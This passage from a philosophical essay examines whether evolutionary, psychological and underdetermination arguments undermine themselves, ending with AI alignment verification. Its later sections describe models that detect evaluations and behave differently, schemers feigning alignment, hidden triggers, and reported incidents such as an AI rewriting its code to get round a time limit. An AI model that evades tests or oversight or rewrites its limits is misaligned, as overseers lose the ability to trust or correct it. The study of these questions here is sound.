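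N and E may not give anyone such a reason. The 95% figure for XX would have to come from trials of the drug, and there are no comparable trials for evolution. Plantinga himself calls the argument for a low probability "pretty weak" in his lecture outline, and suggests treating the probability as inscrutable instead.

The argument is then much less threatening, because being unable to estimate a probability isn't usually a reason for doubt. Fitelson and Sober suspect that many people who understand special relativity couldn't say how probable it is given that birds fly, yet these people have no reason to give it up. Plantinga could answer that a faculty's origin, unlike the flight of birds, is relevant to the belief in question, because it has a lot to do with whether the faculty works. But Lee (2009) also argues, in *Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?*, that an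 inscrutable probability doesn't defeat the naturalist's belief in R.

The explorer's radio doesn't show otherwise, because she had no good reason to trust it when she found it, and she had to rely on her eyes and ears to find it. Reid thought that we may trust our faculties from the start, and Qu reads Hume's *Enquiry* in a similar way. If this view is right, we need something that counts against our faculties before we give them up, and not knowing how likely they were to turn out well doesn't count against them. Plantinga accepts the consequence, which is very hard to believe, that anyone who has no opinion about where her faculties came from, and thinks this through, will lose all her knowledge, even of the trees outside her window.

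He also asks too much of people who do give up R, the proposition that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. Fitelson and Sober point out that someone could doubt that 90% of our beliefs are true and still be confident that at least half are. She would then have reason to check her beliefs, but not yet to stop trusting all of them.

They add that theists can't refute a global doubt either, since they would have to use their own minds to do it. This is true, but Plantinga could accept it. He claims only that naturalists have a reason to start doubting and theists don't. His argument fails because he hasn't shown that naturalists have such a reason.

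### Does fitness beat truth?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, aims an evolutionary argument specifically at perception. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare the things we perceive to icons on a computer's desktop. A blue square icon lets someone open or delete a letter, although the letter is neither blue nor square. Tigers, tables and even space, they think, are likewise a display that helps us act without showing us what is really there. Hoffman still avoids tigers, because what we do with an icon can have real consequences, as when dragging a letter's icon to the bin deletes the letter.

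Hoffman and his colleagues supported the theory with simulations in which creatures competed for territories that held different amounts of a resource. Some creatures perceived the amounts accurately. Others only sorted the territories by how much the resource would benefit them. The researchers calculated how many points each kind would collect, and from this which kind would take over the population. In some of these games, perceiving more detail also used more energy. The creatures that perceived the amounts accurately often died out, especially when more of the resource was not always better.

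A simple example shows why. Suppose that a pile of salt is good for a creature if it weighs between 25 and 75 grams and useless otherwise. Every weight from 0 to 100 grams is equally likely, and the creature sees only two colours and must choose between two piles. If it sees piles over 50 grams as dark and lighter ones as pale, it learns something true about their weight but nothing about which to eat, so it will choose a good pile half the time. If instead it sees good piles as green and all others as red, it will get a good pile whenever there is one, which is 75% of the time, but it can't tell a pile of 10 grams from one of 90.

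*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) proves a more general result about two strategies. A creature following the "truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused its sensations and acts on that assumption. One following the "fitness" strategy chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. If there are n possible perceptions, the chance that the fitness strategy does strictly better, across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 80% for 11 perceptions and 98% for 101.

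But this truth strategy is foolish. Suppose a brown mushroom has a 60% chance of being edible and a 40% chance of being deadly. A creature following the truth strategy decides that it is edible and eats it, while one following the fitness strategy weighs the small benefit of a meal against the risk of death and leaves it alone. A mushroom expert would leave it alone too, because she would take the 40% into account. A creature that kept accurate probabilities for all the states of the world and then considered the payoffs would do exactly as well as one following the fitness strategy, which needs the same probabilities to calculate expected payoffs. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that successful creatures lack accurate information about the world.

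The simulations don't show this either. The creature that sees green and red can tell whether a pile weighs between 25 and 75 grams, so it perceives something true about the pile. The theorem also assumes that we perceive by drawing inferences about the world. Ecological psychologists reject that assumption, because they think animals pick up information directly.

### Fossils as icons

If tigers are icons, so are fossils and the computer that ran the simulations. Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that Hoffman's argument is self-defeating. Biologists believe in evolution because of things they have perceived. If perception doesn't show us what is there, it is hard to see what evidence Hoffman has left for evolution or for his own theory. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, lists self-refutation among the theory's most serious problems. It is more accurate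 to say that the theory undermines itself, because we might be surrounded by icons even if nobody had evidence of it.

Hoffman replies that he doesn't need fossils, because he relies on "universal Darwinism", the abstract principle that when things copy themselves with variations, the variants that copy themselves most successfully spread. This principle applies to computer programs as well as animals, and can be stated without mentioning DNA or physical objects. He also says that his theorem concerns only the senses, not logic or mathematics. He expects selection to favour some ability in logic and mathematics, because creatures gain from reasoning correctly about payoffs, for instance by knowing that two bites of food are more than one.

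He therefore denies that his reason for the theory comes only from perception. If he is right, the doubt applies only to perception, and we can use reason to discredit the senses without discrediting reason too. Bagwell argues that the appeal to universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma.

Hoffman does seem to face an awkward choice. We can use universal Darwinism to work out what would happen if perceivers evolved under certain conditions, but our evidence that we evolved comes from fossils and from comparing living species. If these are icons but still reliably show that our senses evolved, then we can learn a good deal about the real history of the world through perception, which Hoffman's theory was supposed to rule out. If they don't reliably show this, we have no reason to apply the theorem to ourselves.

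He could use evolution the way the traveller used the stationmaster's timetable, arguing only that people who believe in both evolution and ordinary objects contradict themselves. But this argument would give them no reason to believe in icons.

Hoffman's exception for logic and mathematics also faces Reid's question about faculties "out of the same shop". Knowing that two bites are more than one helps a creature, but so does knowing where the branch is before jumping. If usefulness made our simplest arithmetic accurate, Hoffman has to explain why it didn't make our simplest perceptions accurate too. Moreover, choosing between two meals never required as much mathematics as proving his theorem does. Of the four claims, the one to reject here is that we have good reason to believe the theory.

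### Linda the bank teller

Scientists have often found faults in human judgement without casting doubt on all of it. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for recording stars crossing a wire in the telescope about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared careful observers with each other and found that they all differed in this way. Astronomers continued to rely on human observers, but measured and corrected for the differences between them.

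Psychologists have found similar faults in the way people judge probabilities. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told people about a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85% of people given this version chose the second option. In another version, which Rapaport (2007) reproduces in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, people ranked eight statements about Linda, including that she sells insurance and that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes.

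The popular answer breaks the conjunction rule, by which two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. If 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, then at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, and Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make the mistake because they judge how probable something is by how representative it seems.

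People may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman showed different people different lists, with only one of the two statements on each, so nobody could read one as excluding the other. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, gives the results for 86 people who ranked five statements. The feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the plain bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

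The mistake is not hard to avoid, however. Far fewer people make it when asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description. Charness and colleagues found that it was also less common when people were paid for a correct answer, and much less common when they could discuss the question with others.

The psychologists knew by counting that their subjects were wrong. If they had relied on how well a description fitted Linda, they would have given the same answer as their subjects. The theory discredits that way of judging probabilities, but its support comes from a different one. So, of the four claims, the one that is false here is that the reason for the theory comes only from the faculty it discredits.

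### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that humans are irrational. His paper *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* appeared in *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1981, with comments by Kahneman, Tversky and many others.

Cohen argues that we get our standards of good reasoning by arranging people's intuitions about particular inferences into a consistent system, much as a linguist works out English grammar from what native speakers find acceptable. A theory of people's basic ability to reason has to come from the same intuitions, so the ability can't fall short of the standard. For the same reason, no survey could show that English speakers in general don't know English grammar. Experiments may reveal slips due to distraction or misleading questions, or that people haven't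 learned enough mathematics, but they can't show that the ability itself is faulty.

He is right that psychologists couldn't show all human reasoning to be worthless, because they have to reason to interpret their results. But people's intuitions about Linda conflict with other intuitions they hold. Almost everyone would agree that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman showed a group one argument based on this fact and another based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, nearly two-thirds found the second more convincing.

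A ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller wins whenever one that pays $10 if she is a feminist bank teller wins, and may win when the second doesn't, so nobody should pay more for the second. A consistent system of our intuitions will therefore include the conjunction rule, because giving it up would mean giving up much of what we believe about counting and betting. The argument from resemblance would be correct if the standard were simply what most people find convincing, but Cohen's standard is consistency among our intuitions, so most people answered wrongly by his own method. He can call this a slip rather than a faulty ability, but people who regularly make the same slip still have an error to correct.

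### Psychologists test psychology

Psychologists also misjudge probabilities in their own work. In a study published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists to imagine an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result. "Significant" means that a result so strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. They then asked how likely a test of 10 more people was to give a significant result too. The typical answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate would have been about 48%.

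In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychological studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals.

The claim that most findings in psychology don't hold up would undermine itself if the researchers had reached it in the same way as the findings they tested. But the collaboration reported every repeat, whatever the outcome. Journals prefer to publish positive results, so a positive result that arose by luck may be published while the failures are not.

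Suppose, using invented numbers, that psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect a real effect half the time and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. They will get about 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If journals publish only these 95, nearly half of the published results are false, although each experimenter followed the rules. If another team repeats all 95 studies with the same methods, about 27 results, or 29%, will be positive again. Selective publication doesn't distort this second figure, because the team counts its failures too.

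A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong. In the same example, about 25 of the failures would be studies of real effects. The collaboration's results are good evidence that psychologists had been too confident in their published findings, but not that 64% of those findings were false.

To reach this conclusion, the researchers had to trust statistics, their own records and their ability to follow the original instructions, but not any of the 100 findings. Unlike the journals, they didn't favour positive results when deciding what to report. Someone could doubt their statistics too, but would need a separate reason, and other people could then redo the calculations.

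Repeating a study won't expose a mistake that both teams make. If a questionnaire about exercise actually measures how fit people would like to seem, a second team that uses it will get the same misleading answers. To find the error, researchers need a separate measure of exercise, such as pedometer readings.

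## Does the underdetermination of theory by evidence make AI verification impossible?

A psychologist who doubts a questionnaire about exercise can check it against a pedometer. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no such check could ever show that an AI system will go on behaving well. His argument is about large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. He published it in the journal *AI & Society* and in a shorter version for general readers, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025).

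The argument starts from underdetermination, the fact that a finite body of evidence fits more than one theory. Here the theories are about which function a model has learned, meaning the rule that fixes how it responds to every possible input. A function is "aligned" if a model that follows it behaves as human values require. Arvan's paper argues roughly as follows:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what a model has learned mostly by observing its outputs and the activity of its network.
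2. Whatever they observe, every aligned function that fits the observations has endlessly many misaligned rivals that fit just as well, because these differ from it only after some later time or condition.
3. So nobody can reliably infer that a model has learned an aligned function, and misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

In Scientific American, Arvan compares two functions. The first is to tell people the truth. The second is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. Nobody could have told the two apart in 2025. The date has since passed without any model taking power, so the second function no longer fits the evidence, but he could choose a later date.

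### Grue and quus

Arvan's time-limited functions resemble an example that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955, using his invented colour word "grue". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines an object as grue if it is green and observed before a chosen future time, or blue and not observed before then. If that time is the start of 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first dug up in 2031 would be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second.

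Hume asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. Goodman asked why we expect it to resemble the past in one way rather than another, since the green emeralds we have seen so far fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that emeralds are green if first observed before 2031 and blue otherwise.

Arvan's other puzzle comes from Saul Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) illustrates the puzzle with a sum. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits this suggestion. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that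 you meant plus. The 2026 paper uses the puzzle to argue against the idea that a model could learn what words mean from a finite number of past uses.

Kripke's sceptic doubts whether there is any fact about which rule you were following, but this helps Arvan less than he might expect. If there is no fact about which function a model has learned, it hasn't learned a misaligned one either. Besides, people who worry about safety need to know what a model will do, not what it means. A calculator that answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57 is useless whether it is computing quus correctly or addition badly. Goodman's puzzle therefore matters more for verification, because it concerns what will happen in unobserved cases.

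### A million passed tests

Let hypothesis A be that a model always behaves well, and hypothesis B that it behaves well until it meets some condition that no test has included. A passed test changes the odds between them according to this formula:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(pass if A) / P(pass if B)

Arvan is right that passing the tests doesn't change the odds, because both hypotheses imply that the model will pass. The odds also stayed the same when Roxanne checked her fuel gauge against itself. Someone who thought A nine times as probable as B before the first test should still think so after the millionth.

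But tests that leave the odds unchanged don't make B far more probable either. Arvan concludes that B is far more probable by counting the misaligned rivals, but a long list of possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose the chance that a model turns bad in its first year is 1 in 200, in its second year 1 in 400, in its third 1 in 800, and so on for ever. These chances add up to 1 in 100. The count is also less one-sided than it looks, because there are endlessly many well-behaved functions too. For example, a model might tell the truth in English until 2030 and in French afterwards.

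Passed tests do count against many other hypotheses. If a model misbehaved at random one time in a thousand, its chance of passing 10,000 tests would be about 1 in 22,000. The same is true if it misbehaves under a condition that comes up once in a thousand uses, provided that testers draw their tests at random from the situations in which people will use it. Passed tests don't count against B because its condition is, by definition, one that the testers missed. Once they suspect a particular condition, they can often include it, and then they can test that version of B like any other hypothesis.

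### Emeralds, bridges, microchips and friends

Almost any record of reliability fits two hypotheses, that the reliability will last and that it will end at some later time or in some untested situation. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years may be sound, or it may fail next Tuesday. A friend who has been honest for twenty years may stay honest, or she may be honest only until someone leaves her in charge of a million dollars.

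Even when engineers prove mathematically that a microchip's design is correct, trusting the chip still depends on past experience. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million on a recall because its Pentium chip sometimes made mistakes in division. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to mathematical proofs. These proofs cover only the design, so we still rely on past experience when we assume that the factory followed it and that silicon will conduct electricity next year as it does now. Whether anyone could prove such things about an AI system is a separate question, on which there are theorems about what computers can decide.

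If underdetermination makes it impossible to verify AI systems, it also makes it impossible to verify bridges and friends, and the same problem applies to Arvan's own evidence. He mentions that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a philosophy professor, that an AI system built by Sakana AI rewrote its own code to get round a time limit, and that Google's Gemini told a user to die. These reports fit the hypothesis that language models tend to misbehave, but they fit equally well with the hypothesis that models misbehaved until his article appeared in January 2025 and will be harmless from then on. Anyone who takes the reports as a warning is assuming, as people ordinarily do, that the future will resemble the past.

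His remedy has the same difficulty. He thinks we can make AI systems behave adequately only by the means we use with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. We trust deterrence because it has often worked before. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the more specific worry that humanity may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself, because deterrence requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power.

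Arvan could reply, as the traveller did about the timetable, that he uses his opponents' trust in experience only to show them where it leads. That would preserve his logical point that finite evidence fits many functions. But he also offers advice, and for that he needs to believe his evidence. Even his first step, that language models are too complex to understand except by observation, is something people learned by studying them. If evidence never favours a hypothesis over its time-limited rivals, he has no more reason to accept that step than to accept that models were complex only until last week. His argument therefore undermines itself if he makes that claim about evidence, but not if he claims only that we can't be certain.

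Like Reid's partial sceptic, a person who trusts experience about bridges but not about language models needs to identify a relevant difference between the two.

### Are language models different?

When we trust a friend, we rely on her record and on her having the same sort of brain and body as other people. We know from long experience, including our own case, how people usually behave. Language models don't share our biology, which is a reason to start with less confidence in a model than in a person. But that reason depends on the principle that things with a similar construction tend to act alike, which we learned by induction. People can make up some of the difference by studying other models of the same kind.

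Arvan emphasises scale. By his figures, ChatGPT has about 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. He concludes that the functions it could learn are, for all practical purposes, infinite. But there are also infinitely many moments at which emeralds might change colour, and our trust in bridges has never depended on their having only a few possible ways to behave. In one respect, a network leaves less room for B than an emerald does. A model whose parameters no longer change has no clock of its own, so the date can affect it only through its input. Testers can tell it that the year is 2040 and see what it does.

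They might not fool it, however. An emerald doesn't look greener because a jeweller is examining it, whereas some language models can apparently recognise tests. Arvan says that they then give the answers they expect the testers to want. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about such systems, using three assumptions:

- The testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
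- A model can make its behaviour depend on a cue that tends to accompany testing.
- Two hypotheses about the model agree on everything in the observed set but disagree about some cases outside it.

So no behavioural test confined to that set can tell the two hypotheses apart. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails round the bridge, but only half of the later layouts do. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another needs the guardrails to find its way. A third takes a dangerous short cut to save steps when it sees few guardrails. All three would pass the test. He also trained a small language model to comply perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was less direct.

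The third agent succeeds because it can always recognise a test by the guardrails. Suppose instead that a model has a cue that correctly distinguishes tests from real use only 55% of the time. If it misbehaves whenever the cue indicates real use, it will misbehave in 45% of its tests, and its chance of passing twenty in a row is about 1 in 156,000. Santos-Grueiro derives a general limit of this kind: the less information the cue carries, the less a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Testers can therefore weaken this version of B by making their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

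Engineers faced this problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

This is the best difference that Arvan could point to, but it raises doubt only about certain tests. That doubt comes from experiments on language models, not from underdetermination, which applies equally to emeralds. Arvan can't appeal to those experiments if we can't learn anything from experiments about what a model has learned. Santos-Grueiro says that his theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that tests of behaviour remain informative.

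### What could change the odds

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains Goodman's objection to the common view that "all emeralds are green" is a better hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue" because it is simpler. "Grue" means green up to 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. People who grew up with these two words would have to describe our green emeralds as grue up to 2030 and bleen afterwards, so they would find it simpler to say that all emeralds are grue.

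According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in the way we classify things, perhaps by historical accident. An evolutionary explanation makes this preference less accidental, since our ancestors benefited from recognising green things but not grue ones. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) makes a similar argument about learning in general. It argues that no single notion of simplicity can guide us, and that induction works because earlier learning has fitted our expectations to the world.

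Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the simplicity of a hypothesis about a trained network from the simplicity of the algorithm inside it. The algorithm's simplicity doesn't depend on which colour words we grew up with. To behave well only until a certain date, a network needs some way to detect the date and change its behaviour in response, and neither ability improves its results during training. If training tends to produce simpler algorithms, the need for these extra abilities counts against a version of B with an arbitrary date.

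It may not count against other versions. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn to say whatever earns a high rating, which will be the truth wherever the raters can check. The second could well be as simple as the first. Carlsmith also discusses schemers, models that pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later. He suspects that when people call a schemer's goals simple, they often mean that a great many goals would lead to scheming, so training could easily arrive at one of them even if none is simpler than an honest goal.

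We therefore have little reason to expect a model to change its behaviour at an arbitrary time, such as Arvan's midnight deadline. We have more reason to worry that it will behave differently when nobody can check its work, because training might have rewarded that.

Knowing how a model was trained and inspecting its network can also help to decide between A and B, because the two hypotheses may have different implications for what researchers will find. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. Researchers first search the training data for examples that rewarded bad behaviour under special conditions. They would find none for 90% of the models that fit A, but for only 30% of those that fit B, so finding none triples the odds to 27 to 1. They then look inside the network for something that detects a special condition. They would find nothing in 95% of the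 models that fit A and in half of those that fit B. If they again find nothing, and the results of the two searches are independent under each hypothesis, the odds rise to about 51 to 1.

A team could replace the invented figures with real ones by training some models to misbehave under a hidden condition and counting how many of those models other inspectors identify. If part of a network seems to detect testing, the inspectors can also switch that part off and see whether the model behaves differently.

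*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for this kind of work, known as interpretability, because it is hard to tell from outputs whether a model's decision came from sound reasoning or an accidental correlation. It also lists difficulties, such as the size of the networks and the mismatch between what they represent and the concepts people use. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment.

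Arvan replies that inspectors, like testers, see only a tiny sample of the situations a model could face. Again, this shows that they can't be certain. To show that inspection is worthless, he would have to argue that a search is just as likely to find nothing in a model with a hidden trigger as in one without, and the number of possible functions gives no reason to think so. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that answering sweeping objections like this takes only a plausible account of how inspection could work, and that a method that rests on unproven assumptions may still make a system safer.

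### How sure do we need to be?

Most people who work on alignment already accept that nobody can be certain of it. *AI alignment as a translation problem* draws on Quine, and a reply to it likens its argument to the impossibility of disproving solipsism, the idea that only one's own mind exists. The argument rules out a probability of exactly 1 but has no other bearing on the problem. A commenter on *I consider alignment impossible(yes, literally and completely)* traces some of the confusion to the word "alignment", which engineers use for making current systems safe enough and others use for a mathematical solution that covers every case. Arvan's argument counts against the mathematical solution.

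In *AGI Ruin*, even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, asks only for justified grounds, not certainty, for believing that a powerful AI will not kill literally everyone. He thinks this is too difficult for us, but adds that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". His pessimism therefore has to rest on particular obstacles, and evidence about them could make it more or less reasonable.

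Spelda and Stritecky (2025) recommend more testing in response to a different unpredictability result. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, they argue that under certain conditions nobody can efficiently estimate how many mistakes a model will make when someone asks it for something forbidden. They point out that this hinders attackers as well as defenders, and that responsible users still benefit from testing a model and repairing its faults. They connect the result with Gerhard Schurz's defence of induction. Schurz recommends recording how well each available method has predicted so far, and relying on the methods accordingly. In the long run, some ways of doing this are mathematically guaranteed to have an average error almost as low as that of whichever method turns out best. This holds whether or not the future resembles the past.

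This is a way to learn from mistakes, but it concerns an average over many predictions, so it doesn't protect us if the first serious mistake is fatal. Arvan's most important practical warning is that we might discover a model's misalignment only when it is too late to act. Odds of 51 to 1 leave about a 2% chance of B. That might be acceptable in a program that recommends films, but it would be far too high in one that controls a country's power stations. People who decide what a model may control therefore need better evidence as the possible harm grows, and should give the model less control until they have that evidence.

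## What do the undecidability theorems show about AI verification?

A proof that a program will never do something dangerous would be better evidence than any number of passed tests, and computer scientists can prove this for some programs. But in 1936 Alan Turing showed that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. Several recent papers use this and similar later results to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe. Unlike Arvan's argument from the limits of evidence, their case depends largely on exactly what the theorems rule out.

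### Programs that never stop

A program is a finite list of instructions. One that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches 100 will halt, and one that counts until it finds a number that is both even and odd will run for ever. The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt.

Running the program isn't enough. If it halts, we will eventually find out, but if it is still running after a year, it may halt tomorrow. Turing proved that no program can solve the problem. Suppose someone claims to have written one, which we can call Checker:

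1. Given the text of any program and an input, Checker always gives the right answer, "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. We can then write another program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary uses Checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the answer is "halts", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary halts.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker's answer is "halts", Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary halts.
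4. Checker's answer about Contrary is therefore wrong, which contradicts (1).

### From halting to safety

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, an unreviewed preprint, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the text of each program whether it may run. One rule is that no program may ever open a certain safe. The following proof, which Pérez-Acle takes from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that no program can apply this rule correctly to every program:

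1. Suppose that a program called Guard always decides correctly whether a program will ever open the safe.
2. Take any program P and any input. Write a new program that runs P on that input, without letting P touch the safe, and then opens the safe if P halts.
3. The new program opens the safe if P halts, and never opens it if P runs for ever.
4. So Guard's verdict on the new program tells us whether P halts.
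5. Since this works for every P and every input, Guard would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So there is no such program as Guard.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953, is more general. It covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof is much the same. If a program that runs for ever without doing anything lacks the property, we can choose a program Q that has it and write a new program that runs P and then, if P halts, does whatever Q does. The new program has the property if and only if P halts. If the idle program has the property, we choose a Q that lacks it instead. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a program can check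 by counting.

Pérez-Acle points out that the difficulty with the safe is one-sided. If a program opens the safe, running it will eventually show this, but no general method will eventually confirm every program that never opens it. If the rule is instead that every customer must eventually get an answer, no general method will confirm all the programs that follow it, and none will confirm all those that break it. A program that has answered every customer so far may fail the next one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

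### Every program, or this one?

The undecidability theorems are about methods that have to be right about every program. They show that every checker fails on some program, but not that all checkers fail on the same program. Inferring the second claim from the first would be like concluding that everyone has the same mother because everyone has a mother.

We can often prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program won't open the safe if it contains no instruction that could. A gatekeeper who admits only programs proven safe will turn away some safe ones, but will never admit an unsafe one.

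Some programs are still very hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved that there isn't one, so at present nobody can prove that this short program is safe. A gatekeeper can refuse to run it with little loss.

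Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. So a rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, which means the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. This proves that the program is safe, but only if we assume that the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program.

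Such programs seem to be rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% of those whose status was clear were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed about 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while running each for 128 steps missed none of any length. These figures aren't estimates for real AI systems, and an assistant trained to get its programs past a gatekeeper might well learn to write the rare kind.

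### When time and memory run out

Turing's proof assumes that a program may use unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. In another unreviewed preprint, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue that the halting problem returns once a model can use tools. They describe an agent that sends a computer a harmless program to run and, if that program halts, sends it a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will ever send the dangerous program, we have to know whether the harmless one halts.

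They add that if we limit the agent's memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. Every known method for solving problems in this class can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Pérez-Acle finds something similar when only time is limited. If programs may run for at most an hour, a gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sealed environment and see what it does. No gatekeeper who is always right can be much faster in every case, because a program could compute the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then use the remaining time to do the opposite.

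For real machines, the difficulty is usually that answering a question would take too long, not that the question is undecidable.

### Two cases for infinitely many inputs

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no way of verifying AI systems can have all of the following properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
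- Tractability: its running time doesn't grow too fast as systems get larger.

A method can have any two of these properties. For example, a method that certifies everything is complete and fast but useless. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to current language models, because their input and precision are limited. The argument about them relies instead on verifying neural networks being NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

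A very small network shows both how verification works and why it becomes slow. Many networks consist of units that calculate ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has two such units and calculates

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for any x from 0 to 2. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

- If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
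- If x is greater than 1 and at most 2, the first unit gives x and the second gives x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

These two cases cover all of the infinitely many numbers between 0 and 2, whereas a million tests would have covered only a million of them.

Each unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. In this example the second unit can't be on while the first is off, which keeps the number of cases down. But if each unit responds to a separate input, every additional unit doubles the number of cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases and fifty give 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 13 days for fifty units, and about 40 trillion years for a hundred. Real networks have far more units, though good software can often rule out many cases at once.

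We can save time by giving up completeness. When x is between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound takes one step to derive and is correct, but it doesn't show that y is at most 1. Agarwal mentions software that uses such bounds to certify networks over limited ranges of inputs. It sometimes fails to certify a network that has the property, which is usually a less serious mistake than certifying one that doesn't.

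Agarwal's other argument for the trilemma assumes that a fast verifier can only try a limited number of inputs and check the outputs. Such a verifier would face the same difficulty as Arvan's testers. But the verifier in our example read the formula and divided the possible inputs into cases, without trying any of them.

This matters in Agarwal's own illustration, a system with one adjustable number, θ. The system outputs 1 for inputs greater than θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Testers who try only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on can't tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But if they try 0.05 and get 1, they know θ is less than 0.05, and if they can read θ, they don't need to test anything. In large networks it is far harder to work out what the numbers imply, which is again the problem of computing time.

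### Choosing what to build

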